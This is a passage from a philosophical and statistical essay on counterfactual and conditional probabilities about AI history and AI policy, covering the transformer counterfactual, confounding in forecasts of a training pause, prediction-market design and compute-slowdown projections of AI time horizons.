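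Edgington supports this with the example of a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. He tells the mechanic that he would be halfway to Paris if he had caught his plane. The mechanic, who has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that the traveller would be dead. The crash was a rare chance event that had nothing to do with who was on board. No reasonable person would have predicted the traveller's death beforehand, but the mechanic seems to be right. His judgement is also useful, since someone surprised to see the traveller alive can infer that he missed the plane.

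Bradley finds a gap in this account. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. A person who doesn't know about the toss says, "If someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads." That seems true, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.5, because the result depended on there being a toss and so can't be included in S.

Dropping the requirement of causal independence would be worse. Suppose Jim makes a lot of money from housing instead of from the bubble. If S could include the fact that he made a lot of money, it would be certain that he would have made a lot in the bubble, however badly that market did. The same problem arises in the transformer example. A public chatbot did appear by the end of 2022, and if S could include that fact, it would follow that one would have appeared by then without the transformer paper.

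### A perfectly informed expert

Bradley's own solution refers to an imaginary reasoner called Expert. She makes no mistakes in reasoning and knows everything that it is physically possible to know at a given time. This includes most facts about the past but not the future, and she has to infer laws of nature and counterfactuals from what she knows. A person's probability for a counterfactual should be the credence she expects Expert to have:

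P(A > B) = Σ P(e) × e(B|A)

Here each e is a set of credences that Expert might hold at the time of speaking. After the coin has landed, Expert knows it landed heads, so her credence that a bet on heads would have won is 1. She is also certain that the coin landed heads given that someone tossed it, which fills the gap in Edgington's account. She also gets Jim's housing profits right, because she knows he didn't put money in the bubble, and so her credence about what he would have made there depends only on how that market did.

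Conditional credences like these need a definition that works when the condition has zero probability, such as Rényi's. Bradley points out that Expert can easily work out these credences in the example with Jim, because Jim's decision has no effect on the market. But the transformer paper affected nearly everything that matters to the outcome. Expert knows that it appeared, and even with complete knowledge of the actual history, she can't tell which parts to give up when she supposes that it didn't. She would need a rule for that, such as Lewis's late fork or Edgington's causal independence, so Bradley's account seems to leave out the hardest step for AI histories.

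*Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* (Bradley, 2016) shows how a probability can be objective without being a physical property. It contrasts two kinds of ignorance. A passenger who doesn't know when the bus leaves could look at the timetable, but nobody can find out how much rain will fall in Kinshasa on 1 January 2050, even if the weather is deterministic. Bradley calls the second kind of uncertainty structural, and gives political insurrections as another example. For Bradley, chances are the best judgements anyone could make given the physical facts.

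He argues for this with the example of a fair coin tossed five times. Even if the first four tosses land heads, the chance of heads on the last toss is one half. But if we also know that exactly four of the five tosses land heads, the chance that the last one does must be 0. The coin's physical tendency to land heads hasn't changed, so this 0 can only describe a judgement based on extra information. By the same argument, Edgington's updated chances aren't purely physical either.

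### Does luck carry over into the imagined history?

Edgington and Bradley both try to explain why the person who declined to bet would certainly have won. Another response is that she might not have won. When the philosopher Michael Slote published Morgenbesser's puzzle in 1978, he suggested that the correct reply might be "No, if I had bet, the coin might have come up differently." On this view, people who think she would certainly have won are mistakenly treating a chancy coin as if hidden causes had already fixed the result.

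Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, defends this error theory with an example from poker. Doyle holds the three and five of clubs and folds. The next cards are the ace, two and four of clubs, which would have given him an unbeatable straight flush. If the cards came from a shuffled deck, he is right to think that he would have won, because their order was already fixed when he folded. Now suppose that a physically random device generates the cards at a set time after the betting starts. It is still natural to think that he would have won, but Phillips thinks this is now wrong. If Doyle had stayed in, everything that influences the device would have been the same, but the influences on an indeterministic process by definition fix only the probabilities of its outcomes. Doyle can still say that he would have won if he had stayed in and the same cards had come up.

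Edgington replies that the error theory justifies magical thinking. In Bradley's version of her example, a woman who wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets says she is glad she rubbed her rabbit's foot, because otherwise she would have lost. According to the error theory, her claim that she would have lost is very probably true, since a different history would have meant a new draw. Bradley considers this a good reason to reject the theory.

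Phillips accepts the equivalent conclusion about a woman who watches a rival win a lottery. If she had scratched her nose a minute earlier, the rival very probably would have lost. Phillips calls this correct but useless. He doesn't claim that scratching her nose would have lowered the rival's chance of winning, so the conclusion is less absurd than it sounds.

Edgington also argues that we need hindsight to reason about evidence. In her example, a volcano threatened to bury one valley, but an unexpected earthquake diverted the lava into another. A geologist who knows about the earthquake sees that the second valley is buried and infers an eruption, because an eruption would have buried it. Phillips answers that the geologist only needs to know what was likely given both an eruption and an earthquake, which requires no special rule for counterfactuals.

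Most philosophers still think the bettor would have won. *Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021) describes this as the consensus but argues that there is compelling reason to question it. The dispute affects whether causation can be defined in terms of counterfactuals, since the definition would be circular if we had to know what causes what before we could evaluate the counterfactuals.

The probability of an AI history can depend a good deal on whether we keep the actual outcomes of chance events or draw them again. Suppose a history depended on three independent training runs at other laboratories, each of which had a 0.5 chance of success and succeeded. If we keep those outcomes, all three runs also succeed in the counterfactual history, but if we draw them again, the probability of three successes is 0.125. Researchers face the same choice when they re-run a simulation with either the old random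 numbers or new ones.

The more useful answer probably depends on why someone is asking. A laboratory that wants to learn from a past decision should let the chance events vary, because its next decision will involve new ones. Someone who asks whether she lost a prize because of a particular decision will usually want to keep the chance events as they happened. An author who doesn't say whether chance events vary or stay fixed leaves part of the counterfactual unspecified.

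### Neither chance nor credence

Skyrms's and Edgington's accounts both need chances between 0 and 1. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time fix everything else, and many philosophers think that such a world contains no chances between 0 and 1. Some counterfactuals would still be neither certainly true nor certainly false. Edgington imagines drawing a ball from a bag in a deterministic world. If you didn't draw a red ball, the past and the laws made it impossible for you to draw one, so they don't determine how your hand would have moved if you had, or whether the red ball would have had a black spot.

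*Deterministic probability* (Lyon, 2010) argues that science already uses objective probabilities that are compatible with determinism. Its main example is an ice cube in warm water. According to statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles, the ice is overwhelmingly likely to melt, but there is a tiny probability that the particles are arranged so that it stays frozen.

Lyon first argues that this isn't a chance. If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, no further information about the past or present should change your credence in heads. But statistical mechanics gives some probability to the particles being arranged differently from how they are at that moment. Anyone who knew the exact arrangement would rightly ignore that probability.

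In Lyon's view, it isn't a credence either. After the ice has melted, scientists still explain the melting with a distribution that gives some probability to the ice staying frozen, although everyone knows that it melted. The number therefore can't describe what anybody believes. Lyon contrasts this with "an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs", where the probability does express ignorance. That probability is divided among rival explanations of the extinction, and none of it goes to the possibility that the dinosaurs survived.

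The philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and Roman Frigg disagree because they think the exact starting arrangement and the laws of motion fully explain the melting, and the probability only measures our ignorance of the arrangement. Lyon replies that this explanation leaves out the important fact that almost any other arrangement would have led to the same result. He quotes a comparison from the philosopher Peter Railton, who says we learn something about the causes of the First World War by finding out that a world war would have come even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo.

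Lyon calls the quantity "counterfactual probability". It measures how robust an outcome is across a range of alternative situations, though the name is easy to misread as meaning the probability of any counterfactual.

AI history would have such probabilities if its outcomes stayed the same under many small changes to the starting conditions. Imagine a thousand versions of January 2017 that differ only in details, such as who talks to whom, when a manager reads a proposal or which random numbers start a training run. If a public chatbot arrived by the end of 2022 in 950 of them (an illustrative figure), the probability of 0.95 would reflect how AI research worked, even in a deterministic world. To apply this to the transformer, we would count only the versions in which no transformer paper appears in 2017.

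The difficulty is choosing and weighting the versions. Lyon only sketches an answer, in which the weights come from the similarity between possible worlds. Gallow (2021), in *A subjectivist's guide to deterministic chance*, uses the "method of arbitrary functions", which gives a probability of about one half that a roulette wheel stops on black. Slightly different spins lead to different colours, so almost any smooth spread of starting speeds gives nearly the same probability. The method still needs some initial probabilities, which Gallow takes from reasonable credences. The less the result changes from one set of reasonable credences to another, the more objective it is.

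The two analysts' illustrative answers about the transformer, 0.485 and 0.24, are too far apart to meet this standard. A claim about a broad outcome with a distant deadline is more likely to meet it. For example, "Some company would have released a fluent chatbot by 2040" might hold across nearly all the small changes anyone could think of, while "OpenAI would have released one in November 2022" almost certainly wouldn't.

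### Does physical chance reach AI history?

Quantum mechanics, on its standard reading, contains real chances, but it is not obvious that they affect research projects or companies. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that they do, because every successful practical use of probability to describe physical randomness ultimately depends on quantum fluctuations.

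The physicists start with collisions, each of which magnifies the slight uncertainty in a particle's position and motion. They estimate how many collisions it takes before quantum effects help determine which object is hit next. Their estimate is about 8 for a game of billiards, about 25 for a bumper car ride, and less than one for molecules of air or water.

They then apply this to a coin toss. Molecules moving randomly in the fluid around nerve cells make the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a millisecond. For a coin one centimetre across, with the hand moving at 5 metres per second and the flip adding another 5, this uncertainty changes the coin's total rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to swap heads and tails.

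Albrecht and Phillips call this a plausibility argument and acknowledge that a single counterexample would refute their general claim. One possible counterexample is a bet on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event can affect. They reply that such a bet is fair only because nobody chose the digit with its value in mind, and that the randomness comes from the physical process of choosing the digit. Bradley's 2016 paper treats coin tosses as deterministic, so the matter isn't settled.

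If Albrecht and Phillips are right, physical chance surely affects AI history too. A small difference in timing, for example, might have kept Noam Shazeer from overhearing his colleagues in the hallway. The argument could also partly resolve Hájek's doubt that "the transformer paper had not appeared" has any chance at all. Once we specify a starting point, such as the state of the world on 1 January 2017, there would be a chance that the paper does not appear that year, although nobody could calculate it.

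Quantum chance on this scale would also make the dispute about luck matter less in practice. Edgington's account keeps only chance events that are causally independent of the antecedent. If tiny disturbances spread and grow as quickly as these estimates suggest, a change in 2017 would soon have affected the details of almost everything nearby. A training run in 2020 would have involved different people making different choices at different times, so Edgington's account wouldn't keep the luck of the original run. Edgington and Phillips may therefore often give much the same answer for outcomes several years after the divergence point.

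Some of our uncertainty about AI comes from our own lack of knowledge. Albrecht and Phillips set aside a scientist's initial confidence in one theory over another, which they describe as a state of mind and not as randomness in the world. Our uncertainty about whether LSTMs could have supported a good chatbot on 2022 computing budgets is largely of this type. Like the question about the digit of π, this question already has an answer that we don't know.

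### Possible futures and Everett branches

According to the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible result of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of history. The theory gives branches different weights, so one could treat the probability of an AI outcome as the share of the total weight carried by the branches in which it happens.

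People on an online forum about AI risk often refer to "worlds where" making AI systems safe turns out to be easy, and they have argued over this phrasing. One participant objected that readers confuse such possible worlds with Everett branches, and pointed out that AI could kill everyone in every branch that follows from the present. Another agreed that the two are different but thought it overwhelmingly likely that people survive in at least some branches. He added that his uncertainty about AI came mostly from not knowing which model of the situation is correct, and much less from quantum events.

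These positions are closer than they look. A single surviving branch refutes "everyone dies in every branch", but that branch could have such a minute weight that it gives little reason for optimism.

A credence of 30% in an outcome doesn't imply that it occurs in 30% of branches. Someone who knows nothing about the millionth digit of π should have a credence of 30% that it is 7, 8 or 9. But the digit is the same in every branch, so it is 7, 8 or 9 in all of them or in none.

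The same can happen with AI. Suppose that a forecaster is 30% confident that a certain training method is safe, and thinks that it would lead to a good outcome in nearly all branches if it is safe and in almost none if it isn't. A second forecaster is sure that the outcome depends on luck and occurs in exactly 30% of branches. A third is 25% confident that the share is 90%, and 75% confident that it is 10%. In this illustration all three have the same credence, because a credence averages over the possible shares:

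credence in the outcome = Σ credence that the share is s × s

For the third forecaster, this is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The three forecasters should respond very differently to evidence. Research on the training method could move the first forecaster's probability close to 0 or 1, but it would not help the second.

*Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* draws a similar contrast between two kinds of coin. A classical coin lands either heads or tails in one world, whereas a quantum coin lands both ways if many-worlds is correct. The paper concludes that a person's credences should be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a credence alone which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

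Branches don't settle the probabilities of past alternatives either, because even someone who could see every branch would have to decide which ones to compare. Suppose that some branches split from ours before 2017 and contain no transformer paper. The share of those that had a chatbot by the end of 2022 would be a conditional chance, and it would depend on how early they split off. They would also include branches in which a recession, say, prevented both the paper and the chatbot.

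### Which parts could be physical?

A claim about what would have happened without the transformer paper has several parts, and they don't all have the same kind of probability.

| Part of the claim | What its probability could be |
|---|---|
| How close other groups were to the idea in early 2017 | Credence only, because it is a fixed fact about the past |
| What LSTMs can do with a given amount of computation | Mostly credence, because it is largely a fixed fact about engineering |
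| How the paper fails to appear, from a stated divergence point | Chance, if physical randomness reaches such events |
| Whether a later project or training run succeeds | Chance, on the same condition |
| Whether the outcome survives small changes in the starting conditions | Robustness in Lyon's sense, even without chance |
| When the histories diverge, and which facts carry over | None, because the author chooses them |

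The 45% that opened this question therefore cannot be a physical probability, even if the numbers behind it were correct. Somebody who knew everything about the state of research in January 2017 would answer either 50% or 10%. Better evidence about what rival groups were doing could bring us closer to that person's answer. If that answer is a physical probability, no further evidence about 2017 could improve on it.

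## Do forecasts conditional on an AI policy say what the policy would do?

A policymaker deciding whether to back a law that pauses frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models, might ask how likely an AI disaster is if the law passes and if it doesn't. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates from Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, for a pause legislated in the US before the end of 2026. A disaster meant an event caused primarily by AI that did more than $1 billion in damage. Claude gave about 62% with the pause and 8% without it.

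In its written rationale, Claude put the probability of a pause at only 1.5% and argued that Congress would pass one only after a severe shock, which would also make a disaster likely. That doesn't support the conclusion most people would draw from the forecasts, that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely. The author thinks Claude answered the question well, but that it was the wrong question to ask. FutureSearch sells forecasts, including a product meant to avoid this problem, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary conditional forecasts mislead. But a small causal model confirms the point.

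### A pause that follows a shock

The model has three variables: a shock, a pause and a disaster. All its figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative assumption | Shock | No shock |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this situation | 2% | 98% |
| Probability that Congress passes a pause | 50% | 0.5% |
| Probability of a disaster with a pause | 80% | 5% |
| Probability of a disaster without a pause | 90% | 8% |

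The pause reduces the risk whether or not there is a shock. Out of 10,000 possible futures in these proportions, 200 have a shock. Congress passes a pause in 100 of those 200 and in 49 of the 9,800 futures without a shock, so two-thirds of the 149 futures with a pause also have a shock. Disasters happen in about 82 of the 149, so the forecast conditional on a pause is 55%. Among the 9,851 futures without a pause, disasters happen in about 870, or 9%.

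For the interventional forecast, we impose the pause on all 10,000 futures. Imposing a pause doesn't create any shocks, so there are still only 200 futures with a shock. Disasters happen in 160 of those 200 and in 490 of the other futures, which makes 6.5% overall. If we instead rule out a pause everywhere, the figure is 9.6%. The pause therefore cuts the risk by about a third, although the conditional forecasts make it look six times as dangerous as no pause.

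Statisticians call the shock a confounder, because it influences both the antecedent and the outcome. The two forecasts average the same probabilities with different weights:

P(disaster | pause) = Σ P(disaster | pause, s) × P(s | pause)

P(disaster | do(pause)) = Σ P(disaster | pause, s) × P(s)

Here s stands for "shock" or "no shock". The second formula is correct in this model because only the shock influences both the pause and the disaster.

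The conditional forecast is useful to an insurer who has no influence over Congress. If she hears only that a pause has passed, she should raise her probability of a disaster to 55%. The policymaker shouldn't use that number, because her support for the law would not cause a shock.

She can't recover the effect of the pause from the two conditional forecasts either. Small changes to the model show why.

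| Illustrative version | Disaster, given a pause | Disaster, given no pause | Disaster, pause imposed | Disaster, pause ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| Shocks lead to a pause 70% of the time | 61% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| Original model, but pauses have no effect | 63% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Shocks lead to a pause 1.6% of the time | 9.6% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 9.6% |

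The versions with 61% and 63% both come close to Claude's answers, but the pause cuts the risk by a third in one and does nothing in the other. In the last version, the pause works, but the two conditional forecasts are equal because the pause is also evidence of danger, which raises the forecast as much as the protection lowers it. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for customers, is therefore wrong to say that a condition doesn't bear on the outcome if the two forecasts are nearly identical.

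### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions like these into three levels, which *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing corresponds to a conditional forecast, doing to an interventional one and imagining to a backward-looking counterfactual.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains that each level needs stronger assumptions than the one before. Seeing requires only data on how often things occur together. Doing also requires knowing which variables cause which. Imagining requires equations that, given the noise terms, determine every outcome exactly.

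The pause model isn't detailed enough to answer third-level questions, such as whether a disaster that happened without a pause would have happened even with one. A disaster happened without a pause in 870 of the 10,000 futures, and there was a shock in 90 of those 870. If a pause can prevent disasters but never cause them, 80 of the 90 disasters after a shock would still have happened, and so would five in eight of the others, which gives a probability of 65%. If a pause instead changes so many details that the outcome has to be drawn again at random, the probability is 80% after a shock and 5% otherwise, or about 13% overall.

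Both possibilities are consistent with every figure in the original table, so an experiment comparing futures with and without a pause would find 6.5% and 9.6% in either case. It could at best narrow the counterfactual probability to a range. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on how noise enters the model. The philosophers' dispute over whether luck carries over into an imagined history concerns the same issue.

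### Funding and progress in three steps

Once a model does have exact equations, Pearl's method for a backward-looking counterfactual has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise terms from what happened.
2. Change the antecedent by replacing its equation with a fixed value.
3. Recompute the outcome, using the noise terms from the first step.

The same procedure covers the other two levels. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), skipping the first step gives an interventional answer, and skipping the second gives a purely conditional one.

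An illustrative model of an AI laboratory needs only two equations. Funding is in billions of dollars a year, and progress is in points on some index of capability:

funding = 4 + investor mood

progress = 1 + 0.5 × funding + research luck

Mood and luck are independent noise terms that each average zero. Suppose the laboratory received $6 billion and made 5 points of progress. How much would it have made with $2 billion?

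Funding of 6 implies that investor mood was 2, and progress of 5 implies that research luck was 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. If we replace the funding equation with "funding = 2" and keep luck at 1, progress would have been 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points. An interventional forecast made before the year began would have been 2 points, because nobody could have known then that luck would be good.

This calculation gives a single number, but we get probabilities if we're unsure about the equations. Suppose we start with 50% credence in each of two hypotheses: a billion dollars adds 0.5 points, or it adds 1 point. On the second hypothesis, the luck must have been 5 − 1 − 6 = −2, and progress with $2 billion would have been only 1 point. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the value of 1 implied by the first hypothesis is about 4.5 times as likely as −2. Our credence in the first hypothesis therefore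 rises to 82%, which is also the probability that the laboratory would have made at least 2 points of progress with $2 billion.

The calculation also assumes that funding causes progress. Investors may instead follow results, and the correct equation may be "funding = 1 + progress + investor mood". With a mood of zero, that also fits the observed funding of 6 and progress of 5. But then progress would have stayed at 5 even if funding had been cut. Whether AI would have developed later without a certain investor depends on which equation is closer to the truth, and we can't tell that from records showing that money and progress rose together.

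### How forecasters use conditional questions

When forecasting platforms ask conditional questions, they mostly ask how likely an outcome is if a condition is observed, rather than what would happen if someone brought the condition about. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which people forecast an outcome twice, once assuming that a condition comes true and once assuming that it doesn't. In its example, forecasters gave a 56% probability that the market value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't.

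Metaculus notes that a single factor may drive both events in a pair, but hopes the format will help people understand the impact of policy decisions. The format can do that only when confounding is weak or forecasters know how to correct for it. The scoring doesn't encourage this correction, because Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. If a pause has a 1.5% probability, the forecast that assumes one has a 98.5% chance of never being scored. If a pause did pass, the best forecast in the illustrative model would be the misleading 55%.

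The Forecasting Research Institute has instead used conditional forecasts to find out which questions about AI are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). The interviewees gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and named earlier events that would change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

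The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her view. A question gets a low score if the event it covers almost certainly won't happen, even if that event would change her view drastically. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That multiple is rough because it comes from eight forecasters making quick judgements about very small probabilities. The measure also depends on how forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can yet tell whether those changes would be justified.

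*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), an essay by a forecaster at Metaculus, explains a method that compares the joint probability of two events with what that probability would be if they were independent. The result is the same whichever event comes first or causes the other, so the method doesn't show what a policy would do, and it isn't meant to.

In the original pause model, learning whether Congress passed a pause removes about 3% of the uncertainty about a disaster, as measured by entropy. If pauses had no effect, it would remove about 4%. This is because Congress passing a pause is a sign that the risk of disaster is higher, and a pause that works partly offsets that higher risk.

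One of the study's results shows the same ambiguity. The experts' estimates implied that extinction is more than twice as likely if a certain kind of "warning shot" occurs by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found this surprising. He accepted that a warning shot would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but pointed out that it might also frighten governments into acting, and so reduce the risk overall. The published figures combine the evidence a warning shot would provide with its effect on the risk.

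A low score is just as hard to interpret. A platform question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13% of the maximum, compared with 6.34% for the best question from the interviews. This doesn't show that restrictions would achieve little, because the forecasters may have thought them unlikely, or expected their benefits to offset the bad news implied by their adoption.

### Making the decision at random

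Prediction markets in conditional bets, which are cancelled if the condition isn't met, have the same problem. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Perhaps traders expected the no-fly zone to cause clashes between aircraft. But they may also have thought only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would take other risks.

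Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, offers several remedies, of which the most reliable is to randomise. A decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets count and she flips a coin to decide. Otherwise, she cancels all bets and decides as she likes. Traders then have a reason to predict the decision's effect, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the state of the world. In the pause model, such a market would settle at 6.5% and 9.6%. The economist Robin Hanson proposes a similar scheme with two ordinary dice in *Decision Selection Bias*.

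Congress is very unlikely to decide at random whether to impose a national pause. A regulator could randomise smaller measures, such as which laboratories it inspects first, but inspecting one laboratory would reveal little about how a whole industry responds to a pause.

The other remedies need no dice but are less reliable:

- **Timing.** Traders could bet on disasters in later years, given a pause in the next month. A later disaster can't have caused the pause, but a shock could still cause both.
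- **Close votes.** Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the result is nearly a tie, so that the winner is effectively random. A close vote on a pause would probably happen only after a shock. In the model, the market would then compare 80% with 90%, which is the correct effect in those futures but not the average effect.
- **Separate markets.** People could bet separately on futures with and without a shock. Dynomight advises against this because it requires controlling for every common cause and for nothing that the decision itself affects. For example, controlling for how capable AI is a year after the pause would hide one of the main ways in which a pause might work.

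Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even a government's promise to do whatever the market favours would not avoid the problem. ("Futarchy" is Hanson's term for government guided by such markets.) Suppose there are two coins with a market on each. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price when the markets close is tossed. A contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

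Suppose traders will probably learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, the contract's price will rise and it will pay $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. Before traders find out, a contract on coin B is therefore worth almost $1, compared with 60 cents for one on coin A, even though coin A is more likely to land heads.

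In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that these prices mislead, but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises only if traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. He proposes announcing the timing of a decision just before it is made and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, a new market could open before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

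The pause model supports Hanson on this point. If everyone already knows whether there has been a shock, the conditional forecasts are either 80% and 90% or 5% and 8%, and both pairs show the true effect. But policymakers usually want advice on AI laws long before the final vote, and by the time of the vote legislators may have learned things that no trader knew when making the forecasts. For questions asked that early, Dynomight's warning seems more important.

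### Asking for the effect directly

FutureSearch takes a less formal approach, and tells its AI forecaster to imagine that it is in the room with a decision-maker and can influence the choice. The forecaster then predicts the outcome under each option, including how other people would react. In the company's experience, people can read the answers causally only if four conditions hold:

- A specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what would make its members agree.
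- The decision-maker supplies the context, so that her choice tells the forecaster less that is new.
- The decision is soon. Otherwise, the forecaster has to predict what will happen before it, and the decision becomes evidence about those events.
- The decision is hard to reverse. If Congress could pass a pause next month after rejecting it this month, "no pause" covers very different futures.

These conditions suit FutureSearch's main example, a foundation deciding on a grant, but not a pause, which depends on hundreds of legislators and which a later vote could undo. FutureSearch admits it "didn't fix this example". It bases its claim that the method works as well as a great human adviser on reading the forecaster's reasoning. The track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, not for estimates of the effects of decisions.

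Better evidence that AI can forecast effects comes from development economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, compared AI forecasts with results from 635 impact evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or using the average effect from other papers. They were also more accurate when the study's protocol was longer. This tests interventional forecasts, because impact evaluations are designed to measure what a programme causes. But models can learn from a large literature on such programmes, and no one has ever run a trial of a national pause on AI training.

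### Can only one thing change?

Some forecasters object to all interventional questions. They say a pause with everything else the same could not occur, because a pause needs a majority in Congress, and the reasons that persuaded the majority would have other consequences. Since that world will never exist, nobody can score a forecast about it.

Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding of interventional forecasts, which keep the causes of the pause as they were but allow for its consequences. Companies can move their training abroad, investors can sell their shares, and rival governments can respond. FutureSearch instructs the forecaster not to hold other people's behaviour fixed.

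The rest of the objection concerns modularity, the assumption that we can replace the equation for one variable without changing the others. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) mentions it as a requirement for applying interventions to probabilities. In the pause model, the 5% risk after a pause without a shock comes from futures in which Congress chose a pause in calm times. When we use the formula, we assume that the risk would also be 5% if a pause came about in some other way. But the political support that produces a pause probably also helps to enforce it. A pause that few legislators wanted might have large loopholes and be repealed within months, and the risk would then be closer to 8%.

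A different kind of counterfactual is consistent with this point. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that Pearl's method keeps the background conditions of the actual world and changes its causal laws to make the antecedent true. Backtracking keeps the laws and changes the background conditions to ones that would have led to the antecedent. Applied to the pause, it reintroduces the shock, so its answer is closer to the 55%. That answer might interest a historian who wants to know how a world with a pause would have differed from ours, but it doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote.

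A practical compromise is for the condition to specify how the pause comes about. The condition "Congress passes a two-year pause by one vote, with funds for enforcement" describes a world that could occur, and it removes much of the ambiguity also found in "the transformer paper had not appeared".

### What would slower computing growth do?

Models of AI progress use equations in place of a forecaster's judgement about effects. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people need to do it, that the system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%.

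The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the computation used for training. A measures the quality of algorithms, and doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster with more computation for experiments, E, and if β is greater than zero, each further percentage gain is harder than the last.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Suppose also that training and experiments each use a constant share of total computation. Then

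growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total computation

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1%. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of 0.454 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiplier is about 0.9. That is close to the ratio in OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, where the horizon and computation grew at nearly the same rate.

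They then replaced the past growth in computation with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years. The dates are extrapolated from the 2019 to 2025 trend. METR's later estimates show faster growth since 2024, so the length of the delay is more informative than the dates.

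A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. For example, suppose horizons double every 7 months, and then growth slows to one doubling every 14 months. A milestone 4 doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one 8 doublings away arrives 56 months late.

The result rests mainly on three assumptions. One is that F is a power law, which keeps γ constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms stay nearly the same while computation varies. A single value of γ fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They don't consider this evidence decisive. If γ declines, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon comes 7 years late instead of 2.

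A more important assumption is that computation is the only input to algorithmic research. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference to the result. Even if their numbers keep growing at the old rate, halving the growth of computation reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could have a much larger effect. The equations rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on the same hardware, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a process begins. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, also predicts that limits on computation will slow progress somewhat. But it describes substantial automation of AI research as likely once horizons reach tens of hours, and that automation would speed progress up again.

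The third assumption is that growth in computation caused the growth in time horizons. Both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, but so would anything else that followed the industry's expansion, such as salaries or the number of researchers. The historical data therefore can't show that computation was the cause. The Llama and Qwen comparison partly supports the causal claim for training computation, but for experiments the claim comes from the second equation.

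A conditional forecast also depends on the reason for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger investments take longer to carry out. A laboratory can buy up to about $1 billion worth of chips within about half a year, but an investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take 4 to 5 years to build. A slowdown for this reason provides little evidence about whether AI research is going well, so it resembles an intervention. If spending slowed because investors were disappointed with the latest AI models, the slowdown would also be evidence that progress was getting harder. A conditional forecast should then include longer delays than the model predicts for a legal limit on computation.

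Even with the cause settled, the mathematical form of the intervention can decide the answer. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* asks what would happen if an AI company lost nine-tenths of the computation it uses for research and training. It measures capability by "effective compute", which in several well-known models is all past training computation multiplied by the current efficiency of software. There are two obvious ways to represent the cut in such a model:

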